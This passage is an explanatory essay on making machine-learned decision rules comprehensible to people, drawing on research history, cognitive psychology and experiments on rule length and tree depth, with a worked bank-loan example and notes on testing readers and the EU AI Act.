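# Comprehensible machine-learned models: what research on human understanding says about short rules and quick decisions

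## What a comprehensible model is and why people ask for one

A comprehensible machine-learned model is a decision procedure that a computer has derived from data and that people can read, check and use themselves. Research on such models draws on machine learning, which produces the procedures, and on cognitive psychology and human-computer interaction, which study how well people understand and use them.

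Take a bank that decides on small loans with two lines:

- If the applicant has missed no payment in the past year and earns at least $3,000 a month, approve the loan.
- If the applicant has missed no payment in the past year and has held the same job for at least five years, approve the loan.

The bank refuses everyone else. Suppose an applicant earns $2,600 a month, has worked six years in the same job and has always paid on time. The first line fails on income, the second holds, and the bank approves. Working out the model's output for a new case in this way is *simulation*. In *verification*, a person is given an output, such as a refusal for this applicant, and checks whether it follows from the rule (here it does not). A *counterfactual question* is about whether, or how, the output would change if a fact about the case changed. The bank would still approve this applicant after a pay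 rise to $3,200, but it would refuse after one missed payment, because both lines require a clean record.

A loan officer who understands the rule well enough to act on it can tell a refused applicant what would have to change and spot a case that the rule handles badly, such as an applicant who resigned yesterday but still passes the second line. *Comprehensibility* is how well a given group of readers can carry out a stated task with a model. Researchers measure it by how many errors the readers make and how long they take.

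A *learned model* is a procedure that a computer derives from data and that turns facts about a case into a prediction or a recommendation. A program, rather than someone at the bank, could have found the two-line loan rule by searching thousands of past loans for conditions that separate the repaid ones from the rest. Such a search selects for fit to the past cases, and it doesn't favour a result that people can follow unless a designer adds a further constraint.

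Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, described an example in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985). The computer scientist Ross Quinlan had applied a learning program to a chess endgame, king and rook against king and knight. The program had to recognise positions in which the rook's side has a move that, whatever the reply, wins the knight or gives checkmate on the following turn. Chess masters need up to half a minute to judge such a position and sometimes get it wrong.

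Quinlan's algorithm, ID3, produces a *decision tree*, a branching series of questions in which each path ends in an output. It grows a tree that is right for a small working set of examples, then tries the tree on other examples. It adds the ones the tree gets wrong to the working set and grows a new tree from scratch. With 715 chess positions and 49 attributes to ask about, ID3 produced a tree of 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree was as accurate as the best search program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken months to write, and it ran five times faster. But a chess master could not understand the tree, which Michie described as "just a total blackout".

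This is an anecdote, and Michie does not say what the master tried to do with the tree. Presumably the master could have traced any single path. But Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh saw the same thing with other chess material, and industrial colleagues saw it in process control and in finding faults on circuit boards. A decision tree is about as readable a form as machine learning offers, so choosing a readable form is not enough to make a model comprehensible.

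Neural networks compute their outputs through layers of weighted sums, so there is not even a path to trace. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, said that what such networks learn is usually incomprehensible to humans. They proposed TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree that imitates its answers. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), is about the same approach. A reader can learn about the network from the tree only to the extent that the two agree, and a tree like Quinlan's would not help that reader.

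### From readable results to a test of teaching

People wanted readable output from learning programs partly because they used these programs to capture experts' knowledge, and the experts had to correct the results. In the 1970s, engineers built expert systems, programs that give specialist advice and explain it, by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. This was slow, and Michie's group found that the more complex a skill was, the less of it the expert could put into words. But experts also train apprentices with well-chosen examples, and a program could learn from those too. The program then displayed its rules on a screen and the expert corrected them, usually by supplying more examples. According to Michie, the expert's satisfaction depended on whether she understood the rules and whether she could check them in her head; if she could do neither, she had no way to repair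 the model.

Ryszard Michalski had turned this into a general demand in 1983 with a "comprehensibility postulate" for programs that learn from examples. He proposed that their results should resemble the descriptions a human expert would give of the same cases, and that a reader should be able to understand each component as a single piece of information and put it into ordinary language. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim point out in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019) that Michalski considered the postulate crucial, but that later researchers rarely did more about it than prefer simple models.

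The best early example of the value of readable rules came from Michalski's group. In the mid-1970s, by Michie's account, their program learned to diagnose 19 soybean diseases from 307 cases, and the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen wrote a competing set of rules by hand. On 376 new cases, Jacobsen's rules were right 83 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent after much further work, while the learned rules misclassified only one plant. Jacobsen then adopted the learned rules for his own reference. Michie therefore considered the rules a product in their own right, valuable even if no computer ever ran them. He also wanted readable models because a black box may be tolerable in some trades, but hardly in the control software of a nuclear power station or a missile warning system.

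In 1988 Michie sorted learning programs by three criteria, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) describe in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A program meets the *weak* criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the *strong* criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, as rules or formulas. It meets the *ultra-strong* criterion if it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied the same data alone. Quinlan's chess tree would meet the strong criterion, since every node is an explicit question, but the master's reaction suggests that it would fail the ultra-strong one.

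No one documented an attempt to apply the third criterion for some thirty years. Muggleton and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of measuring comprehensibility. A researcher can score a model's accuracy on held-back cases without recruiting anybody, but measuring comprehensibility requires volunteers, questions and an agreed definition, which did not exist. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook therefore defined machine learning by predictive performance alone. Riddle's lecture notes (1998) contain a definition of this kind, in which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. That measure could have been a reader's test score, but researchers used accuracy, and on that measure statistical methods came to displace symbolic ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that supporters of readable models assumed people could understand any model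 made of rules or trees, and so saw little need to measure comprehensibility.

Muggleton and colleagues ran the test in 2018, and the learning program passed. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a fact about an invented chemistry and gave people examples from which to work it out. The participants could not, but when they were given the definition that the program had found, they applied it correctly to new cases. People can therefore use some ideas that they fail to discover themselves, and a readable model is most useful in those cases. The relation was simple, though, with only two steps from one end to the other.

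A later trial found no significant benefit from explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the remaining possible causes most evenly. They analysed results from 144 people in three groups: 40 had only examples and feedback, 62 also read explanations that language models had written from the learned rules, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = .32), on an equivalent problem about a blocked water system (p = .85) or on searching an ordered list (p = .41). Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates used in earlier, successful studies, which is a good reason not to substitute such ratings for tests with human readers.

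In an exploratory analysis, the short expert texts did help with circuits among the 56 people who had started well, but that is fewer than twenty people per group on average, and the result needs repeating. The machine-written texts came from early-2025 models, and newer models may write better ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that programs built to make scientific discoveries should aim to meet the criterion.

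### What a reader has to hold in mind

The earlier example of the loan applicant and the missed payment shows why people can't follow some rules. The reader keeps three facts in mind, changes one of them, applies the first line, remembers that it failed, and applies the second. All this happens in *working memory*, the small store in which people hold and combine items while they reason.

The best-known figure for the size of short-term memory comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 essay "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two". People who hear a string of unrelated digits, letters or words once can repeat about seven of them. Miller's more useful point was that the limit applies to *chunks*, which are groups of items that a person handles as one unit. The digits 1, 9, 4, 5 take up four places in memory, or only one if the listener recognizes them as a year. Miller described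 a man who could repeat about forty zeros and ones after teaching himself to recode them into larger units. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that kept people from rehearsing or regrouping what they had heard, and put the limit lower, at about four chunks.

These numbers do not mean that a rule can have at most seven conditions, or four to be safe, because readers don't need to remember a rule that is written down. They only need to hold in working memory what they must carry from one step to the next, so a long list in which a single line decides each case may demand less of it than three conditions that interact. The number of chunks also depends on the reader. A loan officer may well hold "missed no payment in the past year" as one chunk, a good payer, while a newcomer holds a payment, a period and a negation.

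Michie's remedy for the opaque chess tree, dividing a large problem into nested smaller ones, can be seen in this light, although Michie presented it as good programming practice. WILLARD, which forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States, had thirty modules arranged four levels deep on average, with one decision rule in each. Once forecasters understand a module, they can treat it as one item. Michie reports that WILLARD's forecasts compared well with those of the national storm centre, but describes no test of whether forecasters could follow them.

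*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) recounts that Michie also proposed a "human window", a class of programs whose balance of memory and calculation suits human understanding. Programs for chess endgames can fall outside this window in two ways. A table of millions of positions with their values needs almost no calculation but is far too big to remember, while a program that searches through moves and replies is compact but requires more calculation than a person can do.

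Readers also form a *mental model*, an inner picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict it. A clerk who has worked with the loan rule for a month may stop consulting it and think that the bank lends to people who pay on time. This picture is quick to use and usually right, but it is wrong about an applicant who pays on time but has a low income and a new job, whom the bank refuses. Testing the clerk on typical applicants would not reveal the error, so the choice of test cases matters. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird held that to understand a text is to be able to draw valid conclusions from it, and by that standard the clerk has understood part of the rule.

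### Applying a model, believing it and trusting it

People can understand and apply a rule without believing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but not believable. They use the word *plausibility* for how likely a user is to accept a model. Their examples include two learned rules for predicting that a city has a high quality of life. Both are easy to apply and separated good cities from bad ones well. People gave high ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of life if it has hosted the Summer Olympics, but low ratings to the rule based on the number of records made in the city and the number of companies there.

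Fürnkranz and colleagues treat comprehension as a precondition of plausibility, reasoning that people must understand a rule before they can compare it with what they know. This is a fair account of careful readers, but a hurried reader can find a rule convincing at a glance and still misapply it.

Trust differs from understanding. It is the readiness to act on a model's output without working out the answer again. It can rest on a track record alone, and Jacobsen gave up the handwritten soybean rules only after seeing the scores. It can also persist when the reader's own skill improves. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. People who received them learned more about the task than people who worked without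 AI, scoring 0.47 against 0.32. But when the AI's suggestions were poor, people with AI support scored 0.14 on the decisions themselves, against 0.29 for people without it. Following a model's output when it is wrong is called *over-reliance*, and this experiment suggests that explanations that teach do not eliminate it. A specification for a model that users "understand and trust" therefore sets two separate requirements, and it should require trust only where it is warranted.

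Through most of this history, researchers have assumed that a shorter model is more comprehensible. Designers of learning algorithms have a sound reason to prefer short models, but it has nothing to do with readers. A model with many conditions can fit accidents of its training data and then fail on new cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's complaint in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters. A testable version of the assumption is that, when two models give the same outputs, readers will apply the shorter one faster and with fewer errors.

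The loan rule shows why this is not obvious. Its two lines come to 46 words and mention missed payments twice. The same rule fits in one line of 33 words: if the applicant has missed no payment in the past year and either earns at least $3,000 a month or has held the same job for at least five years, approve the loan. This version is shorter, but the reader has to keep track of an "or" inside an "and".

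## Writing the requirement as a test that readers can pass or fail

A bank that wants to know whether its loan officers find the one-line rule easier than the two-line version can give each version to a group of them and count the mistakes. If the specification only states that "the model must be comprehensible", nobody knows what to count or which result would be a failure. Whoever writes it has to add who the readers are, what they must do, how long they may take, what share of them must succeed, and what to compare the result with. For the bank, that might come to this:

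> After studying the rule for five minutes, and with it still in front of them, at least 90% of newly hired loan officers decide a new application correctly within 30 seconds. Officers who have the rule make fewer mistakes than officers who have only studied 20 past decisions.

The figures are illustrations, and a real bank would set them to suit the job. Thirty seconds is a long time to read in silence while an applicant waits across the desk, but an auditor reviewing refusals could take five minutes over each. The choice of readers matters just as much. Many experiments in this field used students or paid online volunteers, whose scores are weak evidence of how well a bank's own staff would do.

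### Accuracy on new cases

Muggleton and colleagues based their definition of comprehensibility on school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. In their version, people from a given population study a program briefly and then, without seeing it again, classify new material sampled at random from the program's domain. Their mean accuracy is the program's comprehensibility for that population. To test the loan rule this way, officers would study it, hand it back and decide a random batch of applications. If they got 92% right on average, the rule's comprehensibility for those officers would be 0.92.

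The words "without seeing the program again" make this a test of memory as well as understanding, although Muggleton and colleagues showed the program again next to the questions in their first experiment. A specification should state whether readers can see the rule while they answer, because an officer with the rule on the desk needs to remember much less than a paramedic who has to apply one at the roadside.

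The definition gives a score but no pass mark, and a model can do better than an alternative while still scoring badly. In the experiment with the invented chemistry, 21 students who had seen only examples answered an average of 1.8 of 7 questions correctly. After they read the learned rules, their average rose to 5.2, or about 75%. Another 21 students, who read the rules without first trying to work them out, averaged 4.3, or about 62%. The rules clearly helped, but the program would have failed a 90% requirement with either group.

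Fürnkranz and colleagues turned the definition into a comparison, in which one model is more comprehensible than another for a given task if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to random new cases from that task. This suits a choice between the two versions of the loan rule, but the better version would win even if both were bad. The comparison also ignores time, so if officers make two mistakes in a hundred with either version but need twice as long with one of them, the two count as equally comprehensible. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a very similar definition in 2016 work by Piltaver and colleagues, who measured response time when they varied the structure of learned decision trees.

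When there is only one model to test, the natural comparison is with having no model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-step procedure. A predictor first sees a case, the AI's answer to it and a changed version of the case, and predicts the AI's answer to the changed version. The predictor then gets an explanation of the original answer and predicts again, and any improvement is credited to the explanation. The bank could do the same with its rule, but people may also improve because they have thought about the question for longer, so some officers should answer twice without seeing the rule.

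### Three questions to ask about the loan rule

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested readers of rule sets on simulation, verification and counterfactual questions. Their participants recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. For the loan rule, the questions might look like this:

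| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | An applicant earns $5,000 a month, has held the same job for ten years and missed a payment three months ago. What does the bank decide? | It refuses. |
| Verification | The bank refused an applicant who has missed no payment, earns $2,800 a month and has held the same job for two years. Does this follow from the rule? | Yes. |
| Counterfactual | An applicant has missed no payment, earns $3,400 a month and has held the same job for seven years. Would the decision change if the income fell to $2,500? | No. The second line still holds. |

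A reader can verify an approval by finding one line that holds, but verifying a refusal requires checking that both lines fail, so a test that contains only approvals is easier than the reader's actual job. Lage and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false answers, which also keeps participants from guessing the more common one.

To answer a counterfactual question, a reader usually has to apply the rule twice, first to the applicant as described and then to the changed applicant, while remembering the first result. In the six experiments by Lage and colleagues, these questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got them wrong more often. Good results on simulation questions therefore don't show that readers can answer counterfactual ones. If officers have to tell refused applicants what would change the decision, their test needs to include counterfactual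 questions.

The tester also has to decide which applicants to ask about. The loan rule has three conditions, each of which an applicant either meets or fails, so there are eight kinds of applicant. The bank approves the three kinds who have a clean payment record and also have the income, the years in the job, or both. The clerk who checks only the payment record is wrong about one kind, applicants with a clean record but neither the income nor the years in the job. If 4% of the bank's applicants are of that kind, the clerk will decide about 96% of a random batch correctly and pass.

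Both definitions call for random cases, which show how often readers will be right in daily work but can hide a misunderstanding that affects the same few people every time. An officer who never reads the second line, for example, is wrong about only one kind of applicant. The test should therefore include all eight kinds and report the score for each, with a few applicants exactly on the thresholds, at $3,000 a month or five years in the job. Testing every combination becomes impractical for larger models, since ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 of them. The tester then has to list the likely misreadings and, for each one, pick cases where it gives a different answer from the rule.

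### How many readers a pass mark needs

Suppose each officer takes a short test and either passes or fails, and the bank wants to conclude that at least 90% of such officers would pass. The true share may be lower, and the bank may have been lucky with its sample. If the true share is exactly 90%, the chance that *n* randomly chosen officers all pass is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 officers and 4.7% for 29. If the true share is below 90%, a perfect result is even less likely. So if 29 out of 29 pass, the bank can claim 90% with less than the conventional 5% risk of being wrong. The same calculation gives 14 officers for a required share of 80%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%.

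One failure changes the number a good deal. The chance of at most one failure among *n* officers is

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

where the first term covers no failures and the second covers exactly one. For 29 officers this comes to 20%. A result of 28 out of 29 looks excellent, but a rule that only just reaches 90% would do that well or better one time in five. The chance drops below 5% at 46 officers, so the bank needs 45 passes out of 46. With two failures it needs 61 officers.

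The bank has to choose how many officers to test before it starts. Suppose it tests 29, sees one fail, and then adds 17 more to try to reach 45 out of 46. Having two chances to pass raises the risk of a false claim from 4.7% to about 7%.

A good rule can also fail the test. If 95% of all officers would pass, the chance that all 29 tested officers pass is only 23%. If 98% would pass, the chance is 56%, and testing 46 officers while allowing one failure raises it to 77%. A team that expects its model to be good but not perfect should plan for the larger test from the start.

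These are numbers of readers, not answers. Twenty-nine correct answers from three officers show little about the rest of the staff, because an officer who understands the rule will get most questions right and one who doesn't will repeat the same mistake. Officers can also get a single question right by luck. If 80% of officers understand the rule and the others guess at random between approval and refusal, about 90% of the answers will be correct. But an officer who guesses has only one chance in 256 of getting all eight kinds of applicant right.

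### When good scores mislead

Lage and colleagues told participants to aim for accuracy first and speed second. The harder rule sets took people up to about 20 seconds longer per question, but accuracy showed no clear trend. If the study had recorded only errors, the easy and hard versions would have seemed equally comprehensible. A time limit corrects this by counting slow answers as failures. Even without a time limit, slowness can be a sign of poor understanding. Among the 78 students in the first experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, those who took longer tended to score lower (r = −.38).

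Screening participants also makes a model look better. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed the answers of only 367, because nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. They screened people because many online workers were rushing through for the payment, and they acknowledge that this may have raised the accuracy rates. But a bank can't exclude six out of ten loan officers. Suppose 95% of the 367 had passed some test. In the worst case, where everyone else would have failed it, the pass rate among all 900 would be 39%. The true rate would presumably lie between the two. A fair test reports the result for everyone who started and removes people only for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as failing an attention check about something else.

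Asking people whether they understand may be a poor substitute for testing them. In the alien experiments, people generally rated questions as easier when they answered them faster, but Lage and colleagues point out that faster work also meant a higher rate of pay, which could have made people happier with the quick questions.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker connection between ratings and performance. They asked 200 people with university degrees to predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that decided its class, hidden among random ups and downs of about the same size. A coloured overlay showed which stretch of the curve the AI had supposedly used. For one group the overlay marked the right stretch, and for three others it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55%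 of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without any.

People who saw the correct overlay predicted 69% of the AI's decisions on average, while the other groups predicted 63%, 54% and 53%. Guessing would give 50%. Yet in the two worst groups, 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the best group. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the overlay was fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately (between .28 and .43). Relying on ratings would have misled a project team most in the groups with bad explanations.

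Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern that the AI used. Of the 51 people with the correct overlay, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. Only 12 of those 23 described the pattern correctly; 9 described a wrong one and 2 gave none. In the 85% group, 17 people described the pattern correctly, but only 8 of them predicted well.

Some of this gap may come from the measurement. Peaks and valleys in an abstract curve are hard to put into words, and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct description. The participants also had to work out the rule for themselves, whereas a loan officer with the rule on the desk can read it aloud. So the result is most relevant to people who, like the clerk, work from memory or from their own picture of the model. If officers have to decide applications and explain their decisions, the bank should test both.

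The same experiment is a good argument for counting the readers who pass, rather than averaging their scores as Muggleton and colleagues' definition does. With the correct overlay, one cluster of participants scored high and another stayed near chance, so the average of 69% described neither group. If the specification had required an average of 65%, the explanation would have passed, even though more than half of its readers got fewer than 16 of the 20 decisions right.

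A comparison can also be inconclusive. Accuracy differed by 6.6 percentage points between the 100% and 85% groups, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat a fall of less than ten points, or two extra errors in twenty, as negligible. With 51 people in each group, they could neither show that accuracy had fallen nor rule out a fall of more than ten points. If a bank requires a new rule to be "no harder than the old one", it has to state how much harder would still be acceptable, and it may well need more than fifty officers per group to test whether the rule stays within that limit.

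### Trying the test on simulated readers first

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so several groups have built programs to stand in for them. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues trained "proxy humans" on pairs of the information a person would see and the correct decision (*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2024). The tasks included simulation and counterfactual questions, with a refused loan as an example. A proxy trained on correct answers can show whether the information is sufficient for the task, but not whether people would use it in the same way.

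In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to reproduce people's reasoning, including bad reasoning. They first listened to 20 students think aloud while predicting an AI's classifications, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. The students saw five attributes of each wine. In some rounds they also saw bars showing how much each attribute had counted, and in others the bars also showed which class it had counted towards. The researchers identified four strategies. Some students added up the bars, which works well. Others looked only for the longest bar and ignored the wine's actual values, which works badly because an attribute's importance depends on its value.

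Each simulated reader in CoAX follows one of these strategies. Most of the strategies rely on a memory of earlier cases, and each remembered case votes for its own class with a weight of

*S* = *e*^(−α*d*) × 1/√Δ*t*

*d* is the distance between the remembered case and the new one, measured only on the attributes the reader attends to. α is how sharply the reader distinguishes between cases, and Δ*t* is the time since the reader saw the remembered case. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much, and the reader forgets a case entirely once its memory fades below a threshold. The simulated reader's probability of choosing a class is that class's share of the total vote.

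Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoAX to the answers of 335 online participants, after screening out another 165. When participants saw the bars that showed direction, CoAX gave their actual answers a typical probability of about 73%, against 65% for the best of three standard machine-learning methods. Across groups, its accuracy followed human accuracy almost perfectly (r = .988). The researchers had chosen the strategies and settings to fit these same people's answers, which makes the close match less impressive. On a measure that penalises a model for its adjustable settings, two of the three standard methods did better than CoAX with the bars that showed direction.

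CoAX is more useful for diagnosis. When the bars showed importance without direction, a strategy that ignored the bars best fitted 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. A designer would like to know that before running a full test. The researchers also ran experiments on simulated readers alone, with 100 per condition. Adding attributes made these readers less accurate without an explanation and more accurate with bars that showed direction. Rawshan and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to check with real people.

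The bank could not use CoAX on its loan rule yet, because the model covers neither if-then rules nor counterfactual questions. It can also make only the mistakes that its builders have seen. If one person in twenty misreads a display in a certain way, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 interviewees will do so, in which case the simulated readers never will either. If simulated readers fail, the bank has good reason to look for a fault in the rule or its layout before recruiting anyone. Even if they succeed, it still needs to test the rule with its 29 officers.

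### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require some organisations to make AI systems understandable to the people who oversee them, but it sets no pass mark. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets human overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and monitor the system's operation, "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

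According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review names credit assessment among the Annex III uses, so the earlier date applies to a bank whose lending model counts as a high-risk AI system. Both dates are later than the original ones. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, give the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the burden on companies. By October, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

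"Capacities and limitations" also covers more than the three kinds of question test. An officer could answer all of them correctly and still not realise that the loan rule approves someone who resigned yesterday. To test for that, the bank would have to ask its officers to describe an applicant whom the rule would approve but a sensible lender would reject.

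## Setting a limit on the length of a rule

A test with twenty-nine officers can show whether people understand one finished rule, but a learning program compares thousands of candidate rules while it searches, too many to test on people. Designers therefore have the program measure each rule's size. They either forbid rules above a certain size or make the program deduct points for size when it scores a rule. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* that a model under too strict a limit may no longer fit the data. A good limit therefore restricts only what makes a rule hard to use.

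The length of the loan rule depends on what one counts. It has two lines, or one in the shorter wording. It has three different conditions, or four if one counts missed payments both times they come up. The rule can also be written as a small decision tree that starts with missed payments, and the bank refuses anyone who has one. The tree continues with income and then, for people who earn too little, years in the job. It has four *leaves*, the end points that give the output, and applicants reach theirs after one, two or three questions. Whether the rule meets a limit of "at most three" depends on whether the author of the specification meant lines, conditions or leaves.

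### What a line or a concept costs the reader

Lage and colleagues compared several of these counts in their six experiments with imaginary aliens, three about meals and three about medicines. They used *decision sets*, collections of separate if-then rules that people can read in any order, and wrote them by hand to look like learned ones. A line might recommend dairy or vegetables for an alien that is grumpy on a rainy day. One pair of experiments varied the size of the set, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and two or five kinds of food or drug in each recommendation. Another pair introduced one, three or five new concepts. The third pair varied how often the alien's characteristics appeared in the set, from two to five times.

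*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports a simpler series that the same group had run a year earlier, with only verification questions. The group recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of 452. The table gives the extra seconds per question in both series, counting only correct answers. Each range covers the meal and medicine versions.

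| Change to the decision set | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more kind of food or drug in the recommendation | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| Defining the concepts on separate lines instead of spelling them out inside the rules | 12–15 | 8–13 |
| One more appearance of each characteristic | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 (not significant) |

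In the 2019 figures, lengthening a set from four lines to ten adds 6 to 7 seconds per question, while keeping the four lines but introducing three new concepts adds about 18 seconds. A learning program could reflect this by deducting one point per line and five or six per new concept. In the 2018 figures, however, six more lines added 20 to 23 seconds and three more concepts added 14 to 25, so a concept added only as much time as one and a half to two lines. Both series suggest that a concept adds more time than a line, but the ratio is too uncertain to write into a specification.

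The comparison is also not quite fair to concepts, because Lage and colleagues made sure that readers needed every new concept to reach the answer, while coloured words helped readers skim the extra lines. In the 2019 series, each of the alien's characteristics appeared three times, whether the set had two lines or ten. One second is therefore closer to the time it takes to skip a line than to the time it takes to apply one. A loan officer who verifies a refusal can't skip any line. This may be one reason why extra lines took readers longer in the 2018 series, which had only verification questions.

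The 2019 article contradicts itself about where length made a significant difference. Its text reports that extra lines and longer recommendations slowed people significantly only in the meal version, but its results table shows this only for the medicine version (p < .0001 for both effects, against .0032 and .0378 for meals). The table is the better guide, because the researchers corrected for running 66 tests, which means a result counts as significant only below about .0008. Either way, the slowdown per line was about the same in both versions.

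None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy in 2019, but the experiments can't rule out an effect. Each additional kind of food or drug in a recommendation lowered the odds of a correct answer by 13% for medicines and 11% for meals, though neither result was significant after the correction. If these effects are real, readers who get 90% right with two kinds would get about 86% right with five. In the medicine version of the 2018 series, accuracy fell significantly with the number of lines and rose significantly with the number of concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people slow down and think more carefully.

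People in both series could take as long as they liked. In pilot studies for the 2019 series, people under time pressure tended to guess rather than risk giving no answer, and their accuracy was much lower. So if a bank allows 30 seconds per decision, people will probably make some errors where the table shows them taking extra time.

The researchers had expected separate definitions to help and were surprised by the result. An example from the 2018 series shows a possible reason. An alien is coughing at the weekend. One line of the rule set defines "windy" as checking the news or coughing, and another prescribes fruit and grains for a windy weekend. The reader looks for "coughing", finds the definition, remembers "windy" and then searches again for that word. If the rule itself mentions checking the news or coughing, the line is longer, but the reader finds everything in one search.

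Separate definitions also make a set longer, but the added length explains only part of the delay. The sets in the 2019 series had three new concepts on average, and three more lines would have added only 3 or 4 seconds at the rate in the table. Most of the delay presumably came from readers going back and forth.

"Windy" is also an arbitrary name for a cough, so readers had to look it up, and each concept appeared in only two places. A loan officer does not have to look up "good payer", and in some experiments with logic programs, people saved time when they recognised the named concepts. Lage and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with more familiar concepts and with concepts that a set uses more often. Until someone does, designers have good reason to spell out an unfamiliar concept that occurs only once or twice.

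### One path or the whole tree

Designers usually measure the size of a decision tree by counting its leaves. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) compared this measure with *question depth*, the number of levels a reader must follow to answer a particular question. Their 11 trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into mammals, birds, insects and so on. Sixty-nine researchers, university staff and students, most of them from computing, started the 98-question survey, and 52 finished it. They classified animals, worked out which facts about an animal would have to change to put it in another class, checked statements against a tree, and looked for oddities such as flightless birds. Afterwards they rated whole trees.

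Piltaver and colleagues varied one property of a tree at a time. When people classified animals, greater question depth made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the question significantly harder in 16 of 18. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, and hardly any when the answer was near the top of the tree. But when people rated the difficulty of whole trees, their average ratings correlated almost perfectly with the number of leaves (r = .97).

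Both results can be true because someone who classifies an animal reads only one path through the tree, while someone who rates a tree looks at all of it. Take two trees with eight leaves each, in which every question has two possible answers. In the balanced tree, every case takes three questions. In the lopsided tree, one answer to each question leads straight to an output and the other leads to the next question, so a case takes one to seven questions. If half of the cases that reach each question get their output there, the average is just under two questions. The lopsided tree is then faster on average but much slower for a few cases, and a limit of eight leaves doesn't distinguish between the two trees.

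The average number of questions is

Σ *w*ₗ*d*ₗ

where *d*ₗ is the depth of leaf *l* and *w*ₗ is the share of cases that end there. Piltaver and colleagues propose a sum of this kind as a measure of comprehensibility, and a designer can also use the weights to favour short paths for important outputs. With equal weights, the sum matched the ratings of whole trees less well than a plain count of leaves did (r = .74).

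A bank whose officers apply a tree to one applicant at a time should therefore limit the question depth, both on average and in the worst case. The number of leaves matters more when auditors have to search the tree for mistakes. In the survey, the number of leaves came closer to question depth in importance when people checked statements or looked for oddities, because they had to read more of the tree.

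The correlation of .97 is limited evidence. It comes from the average ratings of 11 small trees, none of which people rated as difficult on average, and the trees with more leaves also tended to be deeper. Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to large trees. Their biggest tree had 20 nodes, while the one that baffled the chess master had 177.

In the survey, the tree's format and the use of negation had more effect than the tree's size. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a tree drawn as a diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92. When people checked statements against a tree, a negation in the statement slowed them more than extra depth or extra leaves did, and also led to more errors. The bank could try replacing "has missed no payment in the past year" with "has made every payment in the past year",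 which barely changes the length of the rule.

Accuracy also depended on the reader's expertise. When people had to work out what would change an animal's class, data-mining experts were right 96% of the time and students 83%. When they looked for oddities, experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. A limit that suits the team that builds a model may therefore allow rules that are far too long for the people who use it.

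### Conditions that readers must consider together

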